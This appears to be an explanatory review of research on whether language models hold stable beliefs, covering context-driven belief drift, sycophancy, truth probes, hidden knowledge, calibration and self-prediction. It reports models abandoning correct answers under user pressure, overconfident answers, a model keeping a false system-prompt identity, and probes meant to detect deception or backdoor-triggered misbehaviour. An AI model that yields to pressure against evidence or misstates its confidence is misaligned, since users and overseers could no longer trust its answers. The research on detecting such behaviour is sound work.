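Researchers study this in three stages. They ask the model some questions, have it talk or read for a while, and ask the same questions again with the earlier text still in its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the comparison as

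p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c),

where x is the question, y is the answer, ∅ is an empty context and c is the accumulated text.

The earlier conversation becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, while the weights stay the same. People who have argued for one side over several pages of writing usually keep arguing for it, so pre-training teaches a model to do the same. In a new conversation, that text is absent and the original distribution of answers returns, unless the product carries over notes from earlier chats.

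### What the percentages count

Geng and colleagues paired models from different developers and had them debate for ten rounds. The models debated 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists use loudspeakers before their permit arrives, and 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse. Before and after each debate, the model had to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement.

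GPT-5's stated beliefs changed on 54.7 per cent of the questions. This figure does not measure how far its views moved. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, its ratings moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side.

In another experiment, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2 per cent of the questions. That figure is the average for all 14 texts, although the paper's abstract attributes it to texts from the opposing position. The average was about 34 per cent for the seven conservative texts and about 20 per cent for the seven progressive ones.

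The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The researchers measured behaviour after reading by giving the model a task with tools, and GPT-5-mini judged which side its actions supported. Actions generally shifted along with stated beliefs, though not always by the same amount. Grok 4 changed 51.0 per cent of its answers and 61.5 per cent of its actions after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, and 13.7 and 10.3 per cent after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Some actions are doubtful evidence of a political view. In one task, the model worked at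 a border checkpoint, and turning away an applicant who lacked a visa counted as support for stricter immigration controls. An official who opposed those controls might do the same because the rules required it.

Geng and colleagues do not report how often answers changed when they just repeated the question, so some of the switches may be random. A model that picks "support" with probability 0.8 gives different answers on two independent tries 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Random switches were especially likely on the debate questions, because the researchers chose ones on which models disagreed and wrote the dilemmas without an obvious right answer.

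Chance cannot explain all of these changes. GPT-5 switched its answer on 72.7 per cent of questions when its partner used facts to persuade it, but two independent attempts at a two-way choice would differ at most half the time on average. After the models read a text, their answers also tended to move towards its politics, whereas random switches would have had no consistent direction.

The evidence is weaker for Grok 4 and the progressive texts. Grok 4 switched sides on 14 to 28 per cent of the questions, depending on the text, but its average rating moved by no more than about one point. Many of those switches may have been on questions where it had little preference.

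Facts in the texts do not seem to explain the whole effect. On ten survey questions, three conservative texts made Grok 4 switch its answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rate was the same after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific claims. But they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they could have missed important arguments, for example one about liberty when the question was about gun control.

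*ContextEcho* (2026) covers newer models but measures a different kind of change, drift in a model's persona (its usual manner) during long coding sessions. In one test, replies became longer and stopped following a required format. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly. Geng and colleagues similarly found that stated beliefs changed early in a conversation, although behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

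### Gemini told that it is Qwen

A single sentence in the system prompt can have a lasting effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen. It stopped only after long questioning with convincing evidence against the prompt, or after contrived messages like those people use to get around a model's restrictions.

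Given the same request after less plausible roles from Ren and colleagues' lying benchmark, Gemini almost always dropped the role and identified itself correctly. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a test that compared that answer with Gemini's usual one would wrongly count it as a lie.

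The rival explanation is that Gemini was following instructions, since it is trained to obey the system prompt throughout a conversation. Smith and colleagues reject this for two reasons. When the prompt said "Pretend you are" Qwen, Gemini dropped the role once the user told it to stop. It also did not keep up the roles of fictional characters or unlikely identities such as political figures, although the researchers describe some of this evidence as anecdotal.

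Both observations are also compatible with obedience. "Pretend you are Qwen" sets up a role, so a user's message about roleplaying clearly applies. "You are Qwen" doesn't mention a role, so an obedient model could treat the message as irrelevant. Companies often give their chatbots their own names, so a plausible name also looks more like a developer's genuine instruction than a fictional name does. Smith and colleagues found that users could not easily make Gemini adopt the Qwen identity when the system prompt was empty, which would make sense if Gemini prioritizes developers' instructions over users'.

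A belief should also affect answers that the prompt doesn't specify. For example, if Gemini believed it was Qwen, it should expect to have Qwen's training cutoff and typical weaknesses. Such answers would be harder to explain as obedience, though a model skillfully imitating Qwen could also give them.

### Learning, drifting and giving way

A model is sometimes right to change its answer during a conversation. Suppose it says that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, and the user pastes in a news report of Josh Shapiro's inauguration. The model should change its answer, because the report is new evidence. If its answer changes because of earlier messages that have nothing to do with Pennsylvania, it has drifted. If it changes its answer only because the user insists, researchers call this sycophancy.

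*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns the difference between learning and giving way into two requirements. One is that pressure alone should make no difference:

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q).

Here π gives the probabilities of the model's possible answers, Q is the question, C is the evidence in the context and P is a claim of authority by the user. The second requirement is that the answer should respond to changes in the evidence. A model whose answers never changed would meet the first requirement but fail this one.

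To isolate drift, researchers need earlier text that has no bearing on the question. *AMEL* (2026) has a model judge an item after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, either 90 per cent "yes" or 90 per cent "no". It then compares this judgement with the one the model gives for the same item with no history. The earlier verdicts biased the model's judgement, but the bias did not grow as the history became longer. Even these verdicts may have some bearing on the question, since a history of mostly "no" verdicts could suggest that the user wants a strict standard.

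It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned from a user or given way to them, because a user's claim can be both pressure and evidence. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two by varying whether a follow-up message challenged the model's answer and whether it supplied a different one. In 81 cases, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got a trivia question wrong and repeated the error when asked again. Further requests to answer again corrected two of the errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing.

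Giving the models a plausible wrong answer, without saying that their own was wrong, also turned many correct responses into errors. The effect was much the same as that of criticism. This looks more like a tendency to repeat whatever answer is in the context than an effort to please. However, Tran's models were mostly small, and short factual answers are easy to copy.

Pressure can change a model's answers even when it doesn't include an alternative answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15 to 34 per cent.

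### Whether sycophancy is innocent

The dispute is over whether a sycophantic model has the right answer available but gives a different one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions and treated the replies as what the models believed. They then repeated each question with the user's preferred answer and a biography describing the user as, for example, a mathematician with a PhD. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as "sycophantic lying". A probe trained on these cases could recognise them, and the researchers take this as evidence that models represent when they are being sycophantic.

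Calling this lying has two problems. Deferring to an expert can be a sensible response to evidence, even when the expert is wrong. The probe may also have detected that the model was agreeing with the user, rather than that it regarded its answer as false. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers, where 0.5 is chance.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) supports a more innocent explanation for a common case, in which a model answers a question correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. The researchers studied this in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the result at around layer 12, but no answer was readable until after layer 16, when the user's wrong answer emerged without the right answer appearing first. The researchers describe this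 as biased retrieval. On this account, the opinion influences which answer the model recalls, so the model may never settle on the right answer and then decide to hide it. However, their method of reading answers would miss a right answer stored in another form.

Asking "Are you sure?" instead activated parts of the network that suppressed the model's original correct answer and promoted another. This fits somewhat better with the idea that the model set aside a known answer, but lowering an answer's score doesn't require any aim to mislead.

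Another argument against innocence concerns training. Tran cites research by Sharma and colleagues that traces sycophancy partly to human raters who reward agreement. If higher ratings count as a benefit to the model, a sycophantic falsehood could be a lie under the definition in *Truthful AI*, though not under the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive.

### A changed belief or a changed report

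A before-and-after test cannot settle such disputes, because it records only what the model says or does. If GPT-5 first supports the street artists and later opposes them, it may have found the other side's arguments convincing, conceded the point without being convinced, or continued the part it was playing in the debate. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that stated beliefs may differ from internal ones. Measuring actions too helps only a little, because a model that is playing a part can also act in keeping with it.

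In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

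Gemma could have acquired false beliefs only about chakras, or it could have been staying in character on that subject. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. When they had the model take both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, its internal representations of the facts switched each time the speaker changed.

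## Looking inside the model for a stable belief

Role-play and a real change of belief can produce identical answers, so Lampinen and colleagues also examined Gemma's internal representations. Other inconsistencies are ambiguous in a similar way. A model that contradicts itself may have a single representation of the relevant fact but express it inaccurately in some answers, or it may have no single representation of that fact.

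Researchers look for such a representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Most studies use the hidden states, which in a large model are lists of thousands of numbers. A single number is rarely informative, but the whole list carries information about the text so far, and researchers can read or alter any part of it.

### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a classifier separate from the language model. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and save the hidden state from one layer, usually at the last word. Information in these models flows only forward, so only the last word's hidden state can reflect the whole statement.

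The probe receives the saved numbers but not the statement. The simplest common type, a linear probe, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The result p lies between 0 and 1, and researchers interpret it as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. In geometric terms, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

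A fair test uses new statements, preferably on a new subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated an earlier method with Meta's LLaMA-30B. They trained probes on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts. At the last layer, the best probe classified 82.6 per cent of the facts correctly. But on negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was only 40.8 per cent, worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6 per cent.

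A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 17 per cent, since it would have been wrong wherever it had been right before. The probe therefore responded partly to negation, but it was not detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think it had learned some other feature that accompanies truth in ordinary statements.

A later paper, *Truth is Universal* (2024), reports that the activations of true and false statements differ along two dimensions, and that a probe trained only on statements without negation finds a direction that fails on negated ones. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The second is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, but the signs swap when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained on statements without negation will rely mainly on the second number,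 which separates them more widely, and will get the negated ones wrong. A probe trained on both kinds can learn to use the first. *Truth is Universal* reports a general truth direction of this sort in models of several families and sizes, so the early failures may have come from the probes rather than the models.

### Right answers that never appear

If a probe can recognise true statements, it might also find a right answer that the model knows but doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by comparing how well different scores rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they calculate

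K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

K is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues calculate K with external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and with an internal score from a probe. One external score is the probability that the model writes the answer. Another is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, the model is given the question with a proposed answer, and the probe predicts from the hidden state whether that answer is right. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

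In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1 per cent and "Volvo" 1.2 per cent, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer got three pairs right, ranking by the model's own "True" replies got five, and ranking by the probe got all eight.

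The full experiment tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score gave a higher average K in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2 per cent when they counted only questions where the model also had less than a 1 per cent chance of writing the right answer.

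Some of these cases may be luck. A random score would rank one right answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20 per cent for four wrong answers and 2 per cent for 49. Ranking the right answer first is also a weak form of knowledge. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 per cent probability of being right and "Volvo" 8 per cent, so by its estimate, each was more likely wrong than right.

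Hidden knowledge also explains only a minority of the errors. The models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly with greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7 per cent, and adding any missing right answer to the list raised it to 32.0 per cent. For the other 68 per cent, the probe still ranked a wrong answer first, which suggests that for most of these obscure questions the models had no hidden right answer that this probe could find.

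### A judgement lost at the last step

A model can also compute a good judgement but lose it when it writes its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small models a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and half contained an error. Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

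The researchers then looked at the scores behind the answer. For each conclusion, they calculated the margin

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

When the model must choose between the two words, greedy decoding picks YES if m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, but a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7 per cent of the time.

The remedy is to raise the cutoff from zero to about 2.93. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. A cutoff of zero gives YES for both, while the new cutoff gives YES for the first and NO for the second. To avoid fitting the cutoff to the test, the researchers set it on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same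 effect, shifting the average margin almost exactly to zero and leaving the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged.

This gives a mechanism for some of the contradictions in earlier sections. Across 90 model-prompt combinations, accuracy depended closely on how far the average margin lay from zero, while ranking quality varied much less. Two wordings of a question could therefore produce opposite answers from the same underlying judgement, because one raises every margin and the other lowers it. But ranking quality is an average, so it could stay steady while individual conclusions change places in the ranking.

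Answer labels caused a different error. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, one order of the options made it rank the conclusions almost exactly backwards. It could still separate valid from invalid conclusions, but it attached the wrong letter to each.

A probe ranked the smallest model's conclusions correctly in 96.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 88.7 per cent for the margin. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage was only about one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores. This conclusion fits their own task well but is harder to apply to *Inside-Out*, where K depends only on the order of the answers. Adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged, so a misplaced cutoff cannot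 explain why the probe beat the output scores there.

Some of the judgement that the probe found was not about logic. A probe given only the conclusions, without their premises, still ranked 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, probably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible. The premises clearly mattered for invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped the roles of the people or things involved. On these, the probe without the premises scored 59.2 per cent and the probe with them scored 91.5 per cent.

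The method can also find hardly any judgement to recover. In another task, the smallest model had to judge where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. It again answered YES every time, but the margin ranked only 54 per cent of pairs correctly and the probe 58 per cent.

### How far the line between true and false moves

A model can rank answers well in one setting without having a stable belief. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined how 21 open models classify true statements when some statements that are neither true nor false in the real world also count as true. Some of these came from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names that the models had probably never seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in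 Jamoates".

The researchers made the change in two ways. In the prompting test, they put 100 of these statements in the prompt, then asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. In the probe test, they retrained the probe with the statements labelled as true. In both tests, they counted retractions, meaning true statements that the model or the probe had classed as true before the change but not after it.

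When prompted about the locations of cities, the median model retracted 51 to 53 per cent of its earlier "true" answers after reading invented names, compared with 17 to 27 per cent after reading familiar fiction. The probes retracted less than 2 per cent on cities, less than 4 per cent on medical uses of drugs and less than 8 per cent on word definitions.

The probe test changes only the labels in the probe's training set, so the model's input and activations stay the same. A low retraction rate therefore shows that true statements are well separated from the invented ones in the activations, but not that the model's internal judgement would stay the same in a conversation that treats Norminsk as real. The prompting test may also overstate the instability, because it counts a switch from "true" to "neither" as a retraction even though that is not a flat contradiction. So these results don't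 establish that the models have stable beliefs and report them unreliably.

Familiarity may matter because a model has many associations with Bikini Bottom that mark it as fictional, so accepting one more claim about it has little bearing on real cities. The training text contains nothing about what kind of place Norminsk is. The retracted facts also tended to involve rare words, technical terms and ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. These explanations are tentative because the researchers could not inspect the training data and instead estimated familiarity from each statement's origin and the probabilities the models gave to its words.

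A later study, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, does change what the model reads. It asks how well a belief survives alongside other things the model accepts or leaves open. For a believed statement P, the stability score is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

The statements x are the ones the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability at which the probe still classed a statement as believed. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers have the model read "Given x, P" and apply a probe to the result. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally strongly, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

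The typical score across 12 models was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses, so even a believed fact about a city fell below the threshold when paired with about one in eight other statements. The probability of a statement when it appeared alone explained less than half the variation in stability. The scores changed substantially when the researchers estimated the conditional probabilities another way, so the order of the three subjects is more informative than the scores.

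Dies and colleagues tested whether the scores predict behaviour by pairing beliefs of similar probability but different stability and challenging the model three times on each. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clearly above zero in only 11 of the 36 and clearly below zero in one, so the score only weakly predicts how any particular model will behave.

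### Four standards for a belief

These studies use "knowledge" and "belief" for different measurements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means a probe's readings are mostly right about things the model should know. Probes often meet this standard on settled facts, but a probe for some other property, such as being easy to confirm online, would too if that property coincided with truth on the test.

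Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should strongly disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and rewording a claim should not change the reading. The early probes on LLaMA failed this standard, while the probabilities in the 2026 stability study came closer to meeting it. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of statements obeyed the study's rules of probability exactly, but typical adjustments of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points would have brought the rest into line. *Inside-Out* leaves coherence largely untested. Its definition of knowledge covers every paraphrase of a question, but the experiment used only one wording of each to save computation. The hidden ranking might therefore change with the wording, as the answers do.

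A representation is uniform if the same method of reading it works across subjects. The general truth direction is evidence of uniformity, and the logic probe worked on structures that weren't in its training data. The two stability studies trained separate probes for cities, drugs and words, so they don't show that a single representation covers all three.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because it requires the model to rely on the representation when it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation. The YES–NO margin meets the standard in a narrow sense, since it directly determines the forced choice. The answers that never appeared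 in 1,000 attempts meet it poorly, because whatever ranked them first had almost no influence on what the model wrote.

### Why a probe reading can mislead

A probe learns whatever separates the examples in its training set, which may not be the property its designers intended. Villuri and colleagues showed this with conclusions that models wrote themselves. They compared a probe on the hidden states with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format. For the 4-billion-weight model, the text classifier ranked 94.7 per cent of pairs correctly and the probe only 81.8 per cent. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, so anyone could recognise many of them from the text alone.

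Poor labels can also create a false signal. When the researchers marked conclusions as correct for containing the expected keywords, 15.7 per cent passed, but only 5.5 per cent passed when two advanced language models judged the meaning. A probe trained on the keyword labels learns partly to detect keywords, and it can still do well on new examples labelled the same way.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. We can't tell whether the model uses that information without an experiment that alters the activations.

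The readings also vary slightly with hardware rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three small models and compared their classifications under different batch sizes and number formats. When the model read an identical prompt, only 0.076 per cent of classifications changed. After the model had begun to write, 12.9 per cent changed where rounding had led two runs to produce different words, but only 0.12 to 0.15 per cent changed where the words matched. These probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, so the rates for probes that detect truth could differ. A researcher who compares probe readings taken after a model has written out its thinking should still check that the text was the same in both runs.

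### Fragmented representations and withheld answers

A model's representation of a fact is fragmented if different contexts draw on different internal states, which may not agree. Earlier results show signs of this, such as the separate entries for a fact and its reverse, and the two processes behind the year a model gives and the year it implies. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal in this way. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth that we could read them from.

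Suppose a model says in one conversation that a town is in Spain and in another that it is in Portugal, and each time a well-tested probe estimates how probable the model considers the statement "The town is in Spain". If the estimate is high in both conversations, the model probably has one representation of the town's location, and its second answer does not match it. If the estimate changes with the answer, the representation may be fragmented, though the model could also have learned something between the two answers or taken on a role. If both estimates are close to 50 per cent, the model may have no view. The question of what the model "really" believes makes sense in the first case but may have no answer in the others.

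The first case would also look the most like withholding. Under the Singapore document's scheme, a reliable probe reading that contradicted the answer would be evidence of dishonesty. But a misplaced cutoff led Qwen3-0.6B to approve hundreds of invalid conclusions that its own scores ranked below the valid ones. The base model already said YES almost every time before post-training, so the habit did not begin with rewards for pleasing users.

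More capable models might withhold an answer on purpose, but finding the right answer inside a model would not be enough to show this. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The model could be deceiving people strategically or carrying out a conditioned reflex, and a probe could find the same right answer inside it in either case.

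## Whether models know and report that an answer is unstable

A user who repeats a question can see that the answers disagree, but a model writing one of those answers has no access to the others. Suppose Anna and Ben each say with full confidence that a friend's birthday is 15 June, though both would give a different date if asked again tomorrow. Anna doesn't realize this and is mistaken about her own reliability, whereas Ben knows it and is expressing certainty he doesn't have. To find out which of them a language model resembles, researchers have to measure how unstable its answers are and then test whether it can detect and report the instability.

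### Measuring instability by meaning

Counting different wordings would exaggerate instability, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count different meanings instead. They sample several answers to one question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. In the simplest version of the method, semantic entropy is

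H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum score, about 2.30. Ten identical answers would give 0 even if all ten were wrong, so a low score shows only that the answer is stable. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that vary with the random draw. They say it can't detect misconceptions the model repeats every time, or lies told in pursuit of a reward.

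The test covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for entropy based on exact wording. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the most probable one was true scored 69.8 per cent on the same measure. Measuring disagreement in meaning between the answers therefore distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than asking the model did. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and larger ones seemed to judge their own answers better.

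The grouping can also be wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year, the method treated them as having different meanings and reported uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues take their results as evidence that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, although the models are unaware of it. But the researchers measured the spread themselves, by sampling ten answers. A model can have an informative distribution over answers without being able to describe it.

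### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The easiest way to learn how sure a model is would be to ask it. Its replies are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers often score them with the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence on ten questions and gets seven right scores 0.25. If it had claimed 70 per cent, it would have scored 0.21, and lower is better.

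Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones. The researchers note that people show the same pattern, which can arise because confidence follows difficulty imperfectly. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then gave the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but US life tables put the true probability at 9.6 per cent.

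Some newer models do well when asked how confident they are in their answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guessed at random and always claimed 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

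Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol claimed about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Nearly all its answers fell in the top confidence band, so a user could not have picked out the errors by looking at its confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. Overconfidence depends on the task and the model. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of only 0.008 at its highest confidence level on the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

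Calibration concerns whether an answer is true, not whether the model would repeat it. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a calibrated estimate that the answer is true would be low, but a good estimate that the model will give it again would be close to certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence therefore doesn't show that it misjudged how stable its answers were. Testing that judgement requires asking a model to predict its own behaviour.

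### Predicting their own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their results on nine behavioural tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which is a form of instability. The researchers measured this rate for each academic subject and checked whether the model could predict which subjects had higher rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject.

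The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Abandoning correct answers | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, given its results under other conditions | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.37 | 0.24 |
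| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description did. The largest models did not do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own particular tendencies. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

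If all models behave alike, there is little model-specific behaviour to predict. Models did behave nearly alike on the test of academic ability, but on some tests of agents most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and self-prediction was still poor. The study is only indirect evidence about the inconsistencies in earlier sections, because its tests compare behaviour across situations, not across identical runs or rewordings. A more direct test would be to ask a model how many of its next ten answers to a question will agree, then collect the ten answers.

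*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison suggesting that models can partly identify which of their answers are unreliable. On SimpleQA, a test of short facts, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8 per cent of the questions, and about 43 per cent of those answers were correct (16.0 per cent of all questions). When instructed to make its best guess, it answered almost every question, and its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points while its errors rose by 55.9. Only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong.

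### Signs of an error before the answer

A model's internal states might reveal a coming error before the model states an answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this in a small model with 2.6 billion weights that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model worked through logic puzzles, and a probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the probe scored the successful one higher 75.8 per cent of the time. The same comparison using the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen was correct only 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

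The probe may have worked partly by recognising hard questions. On a second set of puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question predicted success about as well as the probe did. To control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, and the probe still ranked the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ in a detectable way before either reaches an answer.

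However, a separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of text detected the difference about as well as the probe. When several finished answers were available, the probe added nothing measurable beyond checking whether they agreed. The comparison of attempts at the same question was also inconclusive on school mathematics, and Kirin did not test whether the model itself uses the information.

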